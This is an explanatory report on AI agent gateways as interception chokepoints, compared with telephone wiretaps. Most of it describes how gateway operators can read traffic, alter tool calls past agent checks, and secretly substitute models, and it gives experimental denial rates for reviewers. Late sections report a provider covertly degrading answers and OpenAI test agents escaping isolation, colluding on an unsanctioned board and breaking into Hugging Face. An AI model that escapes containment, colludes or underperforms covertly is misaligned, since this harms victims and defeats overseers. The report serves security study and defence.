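# Risks of building interception chokepoints into AI agent infrastructure

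## Wiretaps, AI agents and gateways: the background

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works in a loop, choosing actions that software then carries out. A coding agent, for instance, reads files, edits them and runs commands until it has finished a programming task. The model usually runs on the servers of a provider such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and the agent reaches it over the internet. Many agents send their requests through a gateway, a server that forwards them to the provider and returns the answers. Engineers also call a gateway a router, a relay or a proxy. Its operator, meaning whoever runs it, may be the developers' employer, a software vendor, a reseller of cheap model access, a cloud company or the provider itself.

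Telephone networks contain a much older means of access to other people's traffic, called lawful intercept. It lets authorised agencies tap chosen users of a communications network, and most countries require carriers to build it in. Gateways and wiretap systems serve different purposes and fall under different laws, but both give someone other than the sender and the recipient access to the content.

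In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) define agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols, outside the agents themselves, that mediate how agents interact with their surroundings. Their examples include IDs for agents and "oversight layers" that let a person intervene in an agent's actions. They exclude systems that only keep an agent running, such as its memory or cloud computing. A gateway that only forwards requests falls into this excluded group, but it becomes agent infrastructure once its operator uses it to log, limit or block what agents do.

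### One request, from laptop to model and back

Suppose a developer types "fix the failing build" into a coding agent on a laptop, an example from *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The agent's software sends the model provider the instruction, along with a list of the tools the model may use. The provider then runs its trained model on this input to produce an output, a step called inference.

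The output may be ordinary prose. It may also contain a tool call, the structured part of a model's output that tells the agent's software to act: the name of a tool, and the arguments to give it. Here the tool call is an instruction to run `npm install lodash`, a command that downloads a package of ready-made code. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers, the model never runs anything itself. It emits the structured request, and the developer's own software carries it out. (A few tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers instead.)

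The agent then runs the command and sends a new request containing the earlier messages, the model's reply and the command's result. The model answers with another tool call or finishes. Because each request repeats the conversation so far, whoever can read the tenth request can usually read the contents of the nine before it, including any files and command output the agent has sent. Coding agents are the most serious case, as Xie and colleagues argue, because their tools run on the developer's machine with the developer's authority. If someone alters a tool call on its way to that machine, the agent runs the altered version.

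Each request also needs a credential, a secret that lets its holder use a service. The most common is an API key, a long string of characters that identifies a paying account. Without a gateway, the laptop holds the provider's key. In the gateway setup that Anthropic documents for Claude Code, its coding agent, each developer holds a credential issued by the gateway, and the gateway holds the organisation's credential for the provider. When a request arrives, the gateway checks who sent it, applies any budget and access rules the organisation has set, attaches the provider credential and forwards the request. The response streams back through the gateway.

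Anthropic lists several advantages of this arrangement for a company. The provider's key stays on the server, and the company can attribute spending to a person or team, cap that spending, log every model request, and switch providers without changing anything on employees' laptops. When an employee leaves, the company revokes one credential. But one machine then holds the key that everyone's use is billed to.

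Individuals use gateways for other reasons. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a test of 20 commercial gateways, mentions lower prices, convenient payment, and access to models that are unavailable in the customer's region. It is harder to establish how many agents use a gateway. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a commercial gateway. Of the 25 that were interactive agents or front ends for which a custom address made sense, 23 accept either the user's own credential or a custom address. This is a count of programs that permit a gateway, and it doesn't measure how much traffic crosses one. The sample probably also leans towards programs that work well with gateways, because it was drawn from a gateway's own customers.

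### Where the encryption ends

Agents, gateways and providers encrypt this traffic with Transport Layer Security (TLS), which also protects web browsing. Two machines begin a connection with a handshake, in which the server proves its identity, normally with a certificate, and both sides derive shared keys. From then on they encrypt everything they exchange. Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the current standard, specifies that the data should be "only visible to the endpoints" and that even an attacker with complete control of the network should not be able to modify them without detection. Observers can still see the length of the messages unless the endpoints pad them.

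These guarantees cover one connection between a client and a server, which Rescorla calls its endpoints. When an agent uses a gateway, the server is the gateway, so the agent's encrypted connection ends there. The gateway decrypts the request, which engineers call terminating TLS, then opens a second TLS connection, with different keys, to the provider. Between the two connections, the whole exchange exists as plain text inside the gateway: the prompt, the tool descriptions, the tool calls, their results, and any password or key in a file the agent read. The gateway also decrypts and re-encrypts the response on its way back to the agent.

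This is how the gateway normally finds out which model the agent wants and where to send the request. Luo and colleagues contrast the gateway's operator with an ordinary eavesdropper, who would have to break the cipher, forge a certificate or hijack the network's routes. The operator doesn't need to do any of these, because the user (or the user's employer) gave the agent the gateway's address.

That address is a single line of configuration, which in Claude Code is the variable `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`. Once the variable points at a gateway, Claude Code treats the gateway as Anthropic's own service and, Anthropic notes, cannot detect which provider the gateway forwards to. Wu and colleagues observe that customers of a commercial gateway can inspect its responses and their bills but usually not what it sends upstream. If several intermediaries handle a request, the response may reveal a fault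 without showing which of them caused it.

Many companies run inspection proxies, which, like gateways, can read encrypted traffic. A proxy decrypts what employees' machines send to any website by presenting a substitute certificate for that site. A machine accepts the substitute only if its owner has installed the company's root certificate, which makes the machine trust certificates the company issues. Anthropic says Claude Code also works through such proxies once the root certificate is installed. A gateway needs no substitute, because the agent connects to it under the gateway's own name and the gateway can present its own certificate.

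A model gateway also carries only part of what an agent does. When the agent runs the install command, the laptop usually downloads the package from its server by another route, and only the tool call and the reported result pass through the gateway. Some gateways sit between agents and their tools instead, so their operators can read the traffic between the two.

### How a lawful wiretap works

To start a wiretap, an investigator obtains a court order or other legal authorisation and takes it to the carrier. An employee of the carrier enters the target's number or account into an administration system, which configures the switch that handles the target's calls to copy each call and send the copy towards the agency. The calls still go through as usual.

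*Architecture for Lawful Intercept* (Baker, 2003) describes a system for intercepting internet traffic. It is a draft of a design that the network-equipment maker Cisco published the following year. An administration function passes the authorisation to a mediation device, which sends intercept requests to the points in the network that can copy traffic, collects what they return and delivers it to the agency. The system handles the content of a communication, such as the sound of a call, separately from information about it, such as who contacted whom and when. Cisco offered the design as a general one, reasoning that some requirements recur from country to country even where the delivery formats differ.

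In the United States, the duty dates from the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994), or CALEA. Carriers must be able to isolate one subscriber's communications from all others and let the government intercept them, along with call-identifying information, meaning the origin, direction, destination and termination of each communication. They must deliver both in a form that the government can transmit to a place away from the carrier's premises. They must do this unobtrusively and with minimal interference in the service, while protecting the privacy of communications outside the order and the secrecy of the interception. "Unobtrusively" means that targets "are not made aware of the interception", according to *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General.

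A separate section of the Act requires any interception within a carrier's switching premises to have both lawful authorisation and "the affirmative intervention" of an individual officer or employee of the carrier. Police are therefore not supposed to start a tap there themselves, even with a valid order, and the carrier's employees are not supposed to start one without an order.

Congress also limited the duty. The Act does not let agencies require a specific equipment design. A carrier need not decrypt what a customer has encrypted, unless the carrier supplied the encryption and holds the information needed to undo it. The capability requirements also do not apply to "information services", a category that includes storing, transforming, processing or making available information via telecommunications. An AI gateway looks much more like an information service than like a telephone carrier.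 In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, extended CALEA to broadband internet access and to internet telephone services that connect with the ordinary telephone network. Schneier on Security's *Arguing Against CALEA* (2025), a blog post, reproduces the complaint that the core requirements have changed little in three decades while the networks that must implement and protect them have changed radically.

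### Chokepoints and capture

An interception chokepoint is a point that most of a user's or organization's traffic must pass through, and where whoever controls it can read or alter that traffic. A gateway that handles all of a bank's agent traffic is a chokepoint for that bank. A model provider is one for everyone who uses its models, with or without a gateway, because inference happens on its servers. A gateway that one programmer tries for an afternoon does not qualify because it carries too little of the traffic. A cable between two cities may carry many agents' requests, but it does not qualify either, because TLS encryption leaves its owner with only ciphertext.

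A lawful-intercept system copies traffic, while a gateway relays it, and this affects what someone could do with each. Someone who misuses the intercept system learns what the target said, but the call still arrives unaltered. A gateway's operator can keep a copy too, and can also withhold or change a response, because the agent receives only what the gateway passes on. This comparison applies only to a phone network's intercept function, since a telephone switch also relays every call.

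Some interception chokepoints exist because the law requires them, as CALEA does, and others because a user chose them, as when a programmer signs up with a discount reseller. An employer's gateway is harder to classify because the company chooses it but its developers have to use it. Anthropic documents a setting that makes a gateway the only destination a company's machines may use. Claude Code then refuses any session pointed elsewhere, even at Anthropic's own service. The company can undo this, perhaps by editing one file.

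Whether an interception chokepoint is disclosed or secret has to be asked separately about the facility and about each use of it. Anyone can read CALEA, but the target of a particular tap is not supposed to find out about it. Similarly, a gateway's existence is often visible to the developers who use it. According to Anthropic's instructions for administrators, a developer who opens the status screen in Claude Code sees the gateway's address. What the gateway does with a given request may be less visible. Anthropic advertises, as a convenience of the gateway software it supplies, that an operator can change regions or providers "without developers noticing".

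Capture occurs when someone uses an interception chokepoint without authority, or when its lawful controller uses it beyond their authority. Intruders took control of a Greek mobile carrier's intercept software in the Athens wiretaps of 2004 and 2005. Hackers linked to China may have done the same to American wiretap systems, according to reporting discussed in Schneier on Security's *China Possibly Hacking US “Lawful Access” Backdoor* (2024). Lawful controllers exceed their authority when, for example, a police officer taps someone not named in any order, or a gateway's operator searches customers' source code for its own purposes.

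The second form is hard to recognise unless someone has set the limits of the authority. A court order sets them for a wiretap. For a gateway, they may be in an employment policy or a reseller's terms of service, or they may not be written down at all. Luo and colleagues hold that users who route their traffic through a gateway permit it to read that traffic but not to alter what the agent executes. That seems right for tool calls but is less clear for rerouting, which means sending a request to a model or destination other than the one the agent asked for. Wu and colleagues point out that a fallback model may be part of the service the customer bought, if the operator disclosed it. Without disclosure, the same substitution could be capture, and the two may look identical from the laptop.

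Does sending agents' traffic through gateways expose companies and individuals to the kinds of capture that telephone wiretap systems have suffered? Gateways differ from those systems in that they can change what they carry, and some of their users are free to leave. Do these differences make the danger greater or smaller than the wiretap record suggests?

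## What a gateway can read, change and reroute

Most of an operator's powers come from access to the plain text inside the gateway, between its two encrypted connections. Suppose the agent fixing the failing build opens a settings file that contains a database password. When the agent sends the file to the model, the password passes through the gateway in readable form, although the developer never typed it and may not know that it left the laptop. If the operator only searches the traffic for secrets, the responses are unchanged and the developer sees nothing unusual in them.

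The operator can also keep copies of the traffic, which prolongs the risk. If a company keeps its gateway logs for a year, an intruder who gets in during December can read a password the agent sent in January.

A gateway also often holds the credentials for a pool of provider accounts and picks one account for each request, as Xie and colleagues describe. A thief who steals one developer's gateway key can spend that developer's budget, but one who steals the pool's credentials can call the providers directly. Those calls bypass the company's own spending caps and request logs, because both are implemented in the gateway.

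Anyone who carries traffic can block it, even without being able to read it. A gateway's operator can also block selectively, refusing one developer, one model, or any request that mentions a certain project. Providers block requests too. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily withdraw access to some models when it detects enough suspicious activity in an organisation's traffic. If the organisation labels each request with an identifier for the end user, OpenAI may suspend only that user, but otherwise it may suspend everyone. So if a company sends all its employees' requests through one account without these labels, one employee's security research could lead to all of them losing access.

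### What tool calls alone give away

Some intermediaries never see the user's prompt. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard that agents use to find and call outside tools, such as a map service or a recipe search. The program that offers the tool, called an MCP server, receives the tool's name and arguments and returns a result, but it does not receive the conversation that led to the call. *IntentMiner* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of the user's purpose the server's owner could still infer.

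They assumed an owner who carries out every call faithfully and only studies the tool's documentation, the call and the result. Their method gives these to a language model one call at a time. The model guesses the user's aim from the tool's purpose, refines the guess using the arguments, and checks it against the result. It then merges the guesses from all the calls into one statement of intent.

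Yao and colleagues tried this on ToolACE, a synthetic dataset in which 1,043 of 11,300 dialogues involve tool calls. Six language models inferred the user's intent, and three others judged whether it matched the original request. The match rate ranged from 73% to 86% across the six models. Much of the detail came from the tool calls' arguments. Without them, a question about the languages of Brazil was inferred to be about the languages of "a specific country".

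These figures are high partly because a tool call often closely paraphrases the user's request. In the study's medical example, the agent passes the user's high blood pressure, borderline high cholesterol and prediabetes to a recipe tool as arguments, so the tool's owner doesn't need to infer them. Yao and colleagues also describe a more worrying case, in which an owner sees someone look up normal blood pressure and then ask for low-sodium recipes, and concludes that the person has hypertension. The dataset tests few cases like that. Only 204 of its dialogues contain the word "health", and some of those concern the environment. The study is therefore good evidence that tool calls carry most of an ordinary request, but much weaker evidence that a tool's owner can infer secrets the user never stated.

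One defence that Yao and colleagues propose is a trusted third party, perhaps a government agency, that forwards everyone's tool calls without names attached, so that the tool's owner wouldn't know whose call it was. But unless the agents encrypted the calls, the forwarder could read all of them, which would make it another interception chokepoint. Their other suggestions are to have agents send decoy requests, or to have the server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it.

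### The same words with a different action

A gateway that carries model traffic can do more than observe. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, describe a provider's response as a pair:

r = (text, action)

The provider's response, r, contains text and an action. The text is the explanation the developer reads, and the action is the tool call, including the choice of tool, its arguments and the order of steps. The gateway receives r and delivers r′, which the agent acts on. If the gateway's operator is honest, r′ = r. Otherwise, r′ = ρ(q, h, r), where q is the agent's request, h is the conversation so far and ρ is whatever alteration the operator applies.

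Here is a harmless case. The provider returns

r = ("I'll run the tests to see what fails.", `npm test`)

and the gateway delivers

r′ = ("I'll run the tests to see what fails.", `echo hello`)

The agent prints "hello" instead of running the tests, but the model's explanation is unchanged. The agent's software accepts the altered tool call because it is well formed, and nothing in it identifies the machine that wrote it. A developer who reads only the explanation will miss the change, which is visible in the command. The provider's records contain the model's original, correct tool call.

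This makes the attack different from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to get the model to misbehave. Developers can train models to resist such instructions, but that training does not help here because the model never chose the action that the agent carried out.

Fu and colleagues built a system to test whether real agents would run such actions. It recorded ordinary runs of a coding task and then replayed the responses, so a run unfolded the same way each time. At one randomly chosen turn, it delivered an altered response instead. They used three tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports, and wrote 400 malicious actions by hand, 100 in each of four categories: running hostile code, planting bugs, leaking private data and bringing in compromised packages. Testing every action on all three tasks gave 1,200 trials for each condition.

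They altered responses at four levels of subtlety:

- Level 1 replaces the response with the malicious action alone, without any explanation.
- Level 2 keeps the provider's text and actions and adds the malicious action to them.
- Level 3 also rewrites the text so that it accounts for the added action.
- Level 4 has a language model write the whole response afresh with the action built in, which leaves no seam between original and addition.

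The main measure, the defence success rate, is the share of malicious actions that a check denied before they ran. It was 0% at every level for Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and OpenCode.

All four agents produced that result in modes that approve every action automatically, so no check could have denied the action. Fu and colleagues also tried six settings that restrict or review what the agent does, which is a stronger test, and the rate was still 0%. Claude Code's plan mode, for example, should only read files, but it enforces this through an instruction to the model, and the added action did not come from the model. The agents' built-in reviewers failed because their requests went through the same gateway, which exposed the reviews to the same tampering. The study left out Claude Code's default mode, which asks a person to approve actions, so it does not measure how often an attentive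 developer would catch the change.

Changing the model behind the agent also made no difference to the defence rate, because the gateway alters the response after the model has finished. A developer who judged the agent by whether it fixed the bug would usually have found nothing wrong. After an alteration, the share of tasks that Claude Code completed fell by 0.9 percentage points with two DeepSeek models and by about 7.3 points with Kimi-2.7 Code and Qwen3.6-Plus. Runs became 0.3 to 2.1 turns longer on average. In one run, which began as an ordinary bug fix, the agent downloaded and ran a script from the internet at the fourth turn without prior review.

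Fu and colleagues then added two kinds of check to Claude Code. An allowlist permits a command only if every web domain and package name in it appears on an approved list. In a model review, a separate language model judges each pending action given the task. This time, requests to the reviewing models went directly to their providers, bypassing the gateway.

| Check | Level 1 denied | Level 2 denied | Level 3 denied | Level 4 denied | Harmless actions as a share of all denials |
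|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 34.9% | 44.1% | 31.1% | 30.8% | 30–44% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4% | 48.3% | 41.8% | 39.8% | 21–26% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.1% | 42.4% | 41.5% | 39.1% | 9–14% |
| Review by Kimi-2.7 Code | 49.9% | 40.3% | 42.8% | 44.4% | 41–53% |
| Review by Qwen3.6-Plus | 64.0% | 51.1% | 51.8% | 50.8% | 15–20% |

The best reviewers stopped nearly two thirds of the crudest alterations and about half of the subtler ones. Both reviewers and allowlists have blind spots that better tuning might not remove. An allowlist catches only harms that involve an unlisted domain or package, so it misses harms such as a bug planted in the company's own code. In these runs, file edits never triggered a review, so the 49 samples that work by editing a file got through.

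Small differences in the table probably do not mean much. The allowlist's rate differs by nine points between levels 1 and 2, even though both levels deliver the same malicious action and the allowlist ignores the text, so something other than subtlety is affecting the rates. Fu and colleagues also ran each pairing of task and action only once and describe their rates as specific to the configurations they tested.

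A denial rate of 50% also protects less than it seems to, because each trial contained only one altered action. If an operator made two independent attempts, at least one would get through 75% of the time, though a blocked attempt might put the developer on guard. Fu and colleagues conclude that checks on the developer's machine cannot fully prevent this tampering, and that the provider has to guarantee the integrity of its output all the way to the developer, for instance by signing it. A survey they cite found commercial gateways inserting malicious tool calls into real traffic.

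### Sending the request to another model

An operator can also send a request to a different model without editing the response. Providers themselves do this with requests that their safety systems flag, and they usually tell the user.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a help page, describes how the company's apps, including Claude Code, reroute some requests. Automated classifiers check each request. If one flags a request to Opus 5 as possible offensive hacking, the app reruns it on Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. The user sees a notice, and the answer is labeled with the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus 4.8 until the user switches back. Automatic switching is on by default. If the user has turned it off, the app pauses the conversation and lets the user choose how to continue. The classifiers also check files, search results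 and connected services, so a document the user didn't write can trigger a switch.

Programmers who call Anthropic's models directly get a refusal by default, with a category such as "cyber" or "bio" attached. They can opt in to automatic rerouting, as Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains, and the response then contains the name of the model that answered and a marker where the switch happened. For about an hour after a switch, Anthropic sends requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model. Those responses still include the model's name but not the marker, so a program that checks only for the marker would miss the rerouting.

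OpenAI's handling of flagged requests has varied by product and over time. In February 2026, Matin's *add(core): safety check downgrade warning* changed Codex to warn users when the company's cyber safety checks had moved a request to GPT-5.2. Codex compares the model it requested with the one the server reports, and warns the user once per turn if they differ. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a blog post from April, adds that after repeated flags OpenAI could reroute all of an account's requests until the user went through a verification programme or the restriction lapsed. Around the launch of GPT-5.6, OpenAI described a gentler step, in which Codex shows a message that the request needs extra checks and offers to retry it on a faster and possibly less capable model. For programmers who call its models directly, the company's guide describes errors and suspensions but does not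 mention a substitute model.

All these notices rely on what the provider's server reports. If an agent reaches the provider through someone else's gateway, the report passes through that gateway, and the gateway's operator can rewrite the model's name. Codex would then compare the model it requested with the false name and find no difference.

Some resellers have an obvious motive to do this, because a gateway can send requests to a cheaper model and still charge for the advertised one, as *KBF* (2026), a proposal for auditing such services, notes. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", their term for resellers that offer leading models in restricted regions, use their own credentials and do not document where requests go. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers and audited three of them closely. Of 24 endpoints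 (each is one model sold by one reseller), 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's style of answering with that of known models. Three more differed substantially from the official version. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through all three resellers.

A gap that large matters to anyone who relies on the answers, whatever its cause, but it is weaker as evidence of fraud. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues point out that different behaviour does not reveal which model is answering, that a fingerprint match is evidence of substitution but not proof, and that neither shows what the operator intended. They also do not extend their findings to the 14 services they did not audit. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) singles out their most vivid case, an endpoint sold as GPT-5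 that had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

The customers of these resellers get no notice. They find out by testing, if they find out at all. Substitution need not cover every request, either. Zhang, Zhang and Qin write the mix of answers that a customer receives as

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

where P is the distribution of answers from the advertised model, R that of the cheaper one, and ε the fraction of requests that the operator diverts. When ε is 1, the customer never gets the advertised model. A small ε is harder to catch, because most of the answers are genuine. Their test asks for random digits or strings, since every model has characteristic biases when it tries to be random. When the operator diverted 30% of requests, the test caught it 85% of the time on average, for pairs of models that it could tell apart well enough, and it wrongly flagged 1.7% of honest services.

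Such tests are cheap. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeat five short multiple-choice questions across 250 requests, which cost less than five US cents in total, and compare the frequency of each answer with that of the genuine model. The results are harder to interpret. When Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared providers that openly sell the same model, their test flagged 14 of 15 pairs, which they attributed to real differences in numerical precision and software. Miao and colleagues found that a changed setting can trigger an alarm even when the model is the right one. Tests that rely on a model's prose have a similar problem, according to *AgentProv* (2026), because an honest provider that adds its own instructions to each request may fail them. *AgentProv* uses the model's pattern of tool calls instead.

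A passed test does not rule out cheating either, because an operator who recognises the test questions can send those to the real model and everything else to the cheaper one. A customer can learn for a few cents that something is different, but not whether anyone cheated.

### Safety filters, tool gateways and the kernel

A provider's own safety filter is part of the provider, so it is not strictly a gateway, which sits between the agent and the provider. But the provider is an interception chokepoint for all its customers, and unlike any outside gateway, it can change how the model itself works.

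Anthropic briefly used that power in June 2026. It released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards against several kinds of misuse, most of which visibly moved a flagged request to another model. But if a request involved developing rival frontier models, Fable 5 would still answer it, less effectively and without telling the user, according to the original system card released with the model (reproduced in Willison, 2026). The methods included changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity and applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

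Researchers and developers protested within hours, and some called it secret sabotage. Anthropic apologised and changed course. According to the revised Anthropic *System Card* (2026), whose changelog records the correction on June 11, flagged requests in the apps fall back to an Opus model and the user is notified, while flagged direct calls return a refusal and a reason.

Whether the first version amounted to capture depends on what authority Anthropic had. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models, so it could have refused these requests openly. Its authority to pretend to help is less clear. Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard in one paragraph of a 319-page document, but it hid each use from the person affected. Wiretaps are also authorised by a public statute and carried out in secret, but each one needs a court order or similar authorisation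 from outside the company, which Anthropic's classifier did not.

Gateways for tools fit the definition more easily. A company can place one between its agents and the MCP servers they use, and the gateway's operator can then read, block or alter the calls and results that pass through. If the operator alters a result, the model will reason from the false version as if the tool had returned it. The study by Yao and colleagues concerns what a tool's owner can infer from the calls it receives. A gateway's operator sees the calls to every tool behind it and can presumably infer at least as much. The operator cannot reroute inference to another model, because those requests take a different path, and cannot intercept calls to tools that run on the laptop itself, such as the command line. A tool gateway is therefore an interception chokepoint only where most of an agent's tool calls go to outside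 services.

The definition fits least well when interception happens inside the operating system. The conference talk *Enchant Your AI and APIs with eBPF Magic* (Finneran, 2026) demonstrates this with eBPF, which lets an administrator run small programs inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. These programs attach where applications open network connections, and can filter prompts, swap models and limit usage without changing the application's code or restarting it. Finneran is concerned about AI-written software that runs in a company's systems although nobody there really owns it.

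The application encrypts its traffic before handing it to the kernel, so a program at the network connection would normally see only ciphertext. To change a prompt, the administrator also needs access to the plain text, for instance by diverting the connection to a proxy whose certificate the machine trusts. That proxy counts as a gateway because it forwards the agent's traffic and can alter it. Developers can see other gateways by their address in the agent's configuration, but here the agent still has the provider's ordinary address, so a status screen that displays the configured address would show nothing unusual.

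On a single laptop this adds little, because anyone who controls the kernel can already read the files and change the commands directly. It matters more on a shared cluster, where one administrator's program can redirect the traffic of many teams' agents, and those teams may have no reason to suspect they are using a gateway.

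## The case for monitoring agents at one point

The access that lets a gateway's operator read a database password also lets a company notice when one of its agents sends a password out. Supporters of routing agents' traffic through a single monitored point expect it to make credentials and costs easier to manage, help organisations enforce their rules and detect attacks and misbehaving agents, and give investigators a record of what happened.

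A gateway helps control credentials and cost because it allows individual credentials and spending caps. In mid-2026, many of OpenAI's research agents instead shared one credential for an internal server that supplied software packages, according to OpenAI's technical report on the break-in at Hugging Face, described below. Staff cannot tell from a shared credential alone which agent made a request, and they cannot withdraw the credential from just one agent. OpenAI removed the credential from new research workloads in July.

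One argument for a gateway is that it can enforce rules whether or not the model cooperates. In the conference talk *Agentic AI Gateway Enforcement of the OWASP Top 10*, Ottenheimer (2026) presents an open-source gateway as "a switchboard between the model and its actions". The gateway lets some actions go ahead automatically, holds others for a person's approval, and blocks the rest. It also keeps a signed append-only log, so nobody can alter or remove old entries undetected. According to the talk's summary, a hostile model "can't reach or bypass these controls". After what happened at OpenAI, it is hard to promise that of any single control.

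### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the most detailed case for detection and record-keeping. It defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom certain agents are used. It focuses on agents whose models run on a company's servers, because that company, usually the provider, already handles everything the agent receives and produces.

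One of their measures is an agent identifier, which marks an agent's output. In a request to a bank's software, it could be a short label in the header. The label might reveal only that some agent is involved, or it might point to a particular agent and a card with details such as its underlying model, permissions and user. If people report an agent for running a scam, a regulator could match the identifier to the card and ask the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down.

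Real-time monitoring software checks agents' actions as they happen and flags or blocks problems. It works best for clear rules, such as spending caps, limits on tools and bans on sending out sensitive data. It could also pause an unusually large payment until the user confirms it, as banks do when they suspect fraud. The argument for monitoring many agents from one place is that some problems are visible only across agents. Price-fixing takes several agents, so examining one won't reveal it. Thousands of agents moving money quickly between accounts at the same time could overload a system, even though a single agent doing so may be harmless.

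An operator can monitor agent traffic without storing it. Chan and colleagues compare this to a filter in a messaging app, which can delete a harmful message without storing the conversation. This would avoid much of the danger from stolen logs, but in practice operators may still keep some data. Chan and colleagues note that Google's "no-logging" option for business customers still kept logs for 72 hours.

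Their remaining measure, activity logs, does require storage. Logs let investigators trace a harm to an agent's action and perhaps to a choice its user made. They can range from summaries of important actions to a full record for agents in high-risk work. Investigating some harms would require keeping logs for a long time. If a hiring agent is slightly biased, the bias may become visible only after years and across many companies, and by then the agent may no longer be running.

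Chan and colleagues also warn that governments or the companies themselves could use records of agents for unjustified surveillance. If agents do much of what people used to do for themselves, these records are close to being records of people, and they are easier to collect because the activity already passes through one company. Chan and colleagues would therefore limit collection according to risk and give investigators only as much as they need. A researcher might receive statistics, while someone who wanted a named user's records would have to show a compelling need, perhaps to an independent adjudicator. They present these measures as options for further study and do not call for immediate adoption.

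They also consider agents that no provider can observe. A user can download a model and run it on private hardware or rented servers, or combine models from several companies so that none of them handles the whole task. They suggest that cloud companies could notice very large deployments from the computing power used and ask the customer for proof of monitoring. Banks, websites and other services could also refuse agents without a recognised identifier.

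A handful of companies dominate cloud computing, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society, and a company with poor security could expose the resulting data to attackers. If useful services admitted only agents from certified companies, users would have to accept whatever logging those companies chose. Chan and colleagues suggest voluntary standards, open-source identifiers, and requirements only for risky services such as laboratories that handle pathogens. This arrangement would intrude least on privacy, but it is also the weakest against malicious users, the people it most needs to catch. Chan and colleagues concede that voluntary standards may do little about such users, who can also have an agent operate a website as a person would.

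### From one gateway to a wider system

In their 2025 proposal for agent infrastructure, Chan and colleagues draw an analogy to road safety. Training a model to behave well is like training drivers, but roads also have traffic lights, emergency lanes and speed cameras, which work whether drivers are good or bad. They give agent infrastructure three functions: attributing actions to agents and people, shaping how agents interact, and detecting and remedying harm.

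Attribution would include "identity binding", which links an agent to a person or company that can answer for it. The identity need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it when needed, such as in a criminal investigation, as internet providers do with customer details. Users' identities would still be visible to the intermediary, and Chan and colleagues leave open how the arrangement would work for agents. Some of their other proposals don't need a central party. A company can benefit from a tool that undoes an agent's mistakes even if nobody else adopts one, whereas an agent ID is useful only if others recognise it.

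Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), most of them at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argue more urgently that detecting agents that carry out cyberattacks "should be elevated as a strategic priority". Defenders cannot shut down an attack or adapt to it until they have found it, and governments have little evidence of how common such attacks are. The paper also cites research in which modest improvements in detection sharply reduced attackers' chances of success.

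Mittelsteadt and colleagues' leading example supports monitoring by providers. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state, using Claude Code against about 30 organisations. Agents did 80–90% of the work. Anthropic could notice because the attackers' requests ran on its models. But Mittelsteadt and colleagues also describe a compromise of Mexican government bodies and water utilities, discovered in February 2026, in which the attackers used both OpenAI's models and Claude, so neither provider would have handled all the requests.

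They expect attackers to spread their work over more models, vendors and platforms, until no single observation point can gather enough data. They propose "detection-in-depth", in which different organisations run several kinds of detection. It includes agent IDs for critical infrastructure, decoy systems that attract attacking agents, AI tools that sort security alerts, and an international exchange where model providers and cloud companies pool warnings. This supports more monitoring, but only partly supports doing it at one point. A company's gateway would be one contributor, and an attacker who avoided it would have to avoid the others too.

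### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when some of the agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, reached the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of these joined the attack.

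The incident is a favourable test of central records because OpenAI ran the models itself. It had transcripts of the agents' commands, the results and the models' written reasoning, probably more than a customer's gateway would hold. OpenAI considers raw reasoning so confidential that it let the investigators publish only thirty verbatim snippets.

But OpenAI was not monitoring that reasoning during these tests, although it already had software that checks models' reasoning for misbehaviour, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That seems plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans. However, OpenAI made this judgement after the incident, and it used what it learned from its investigation to improve the monitors for its retrospective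 reviews.

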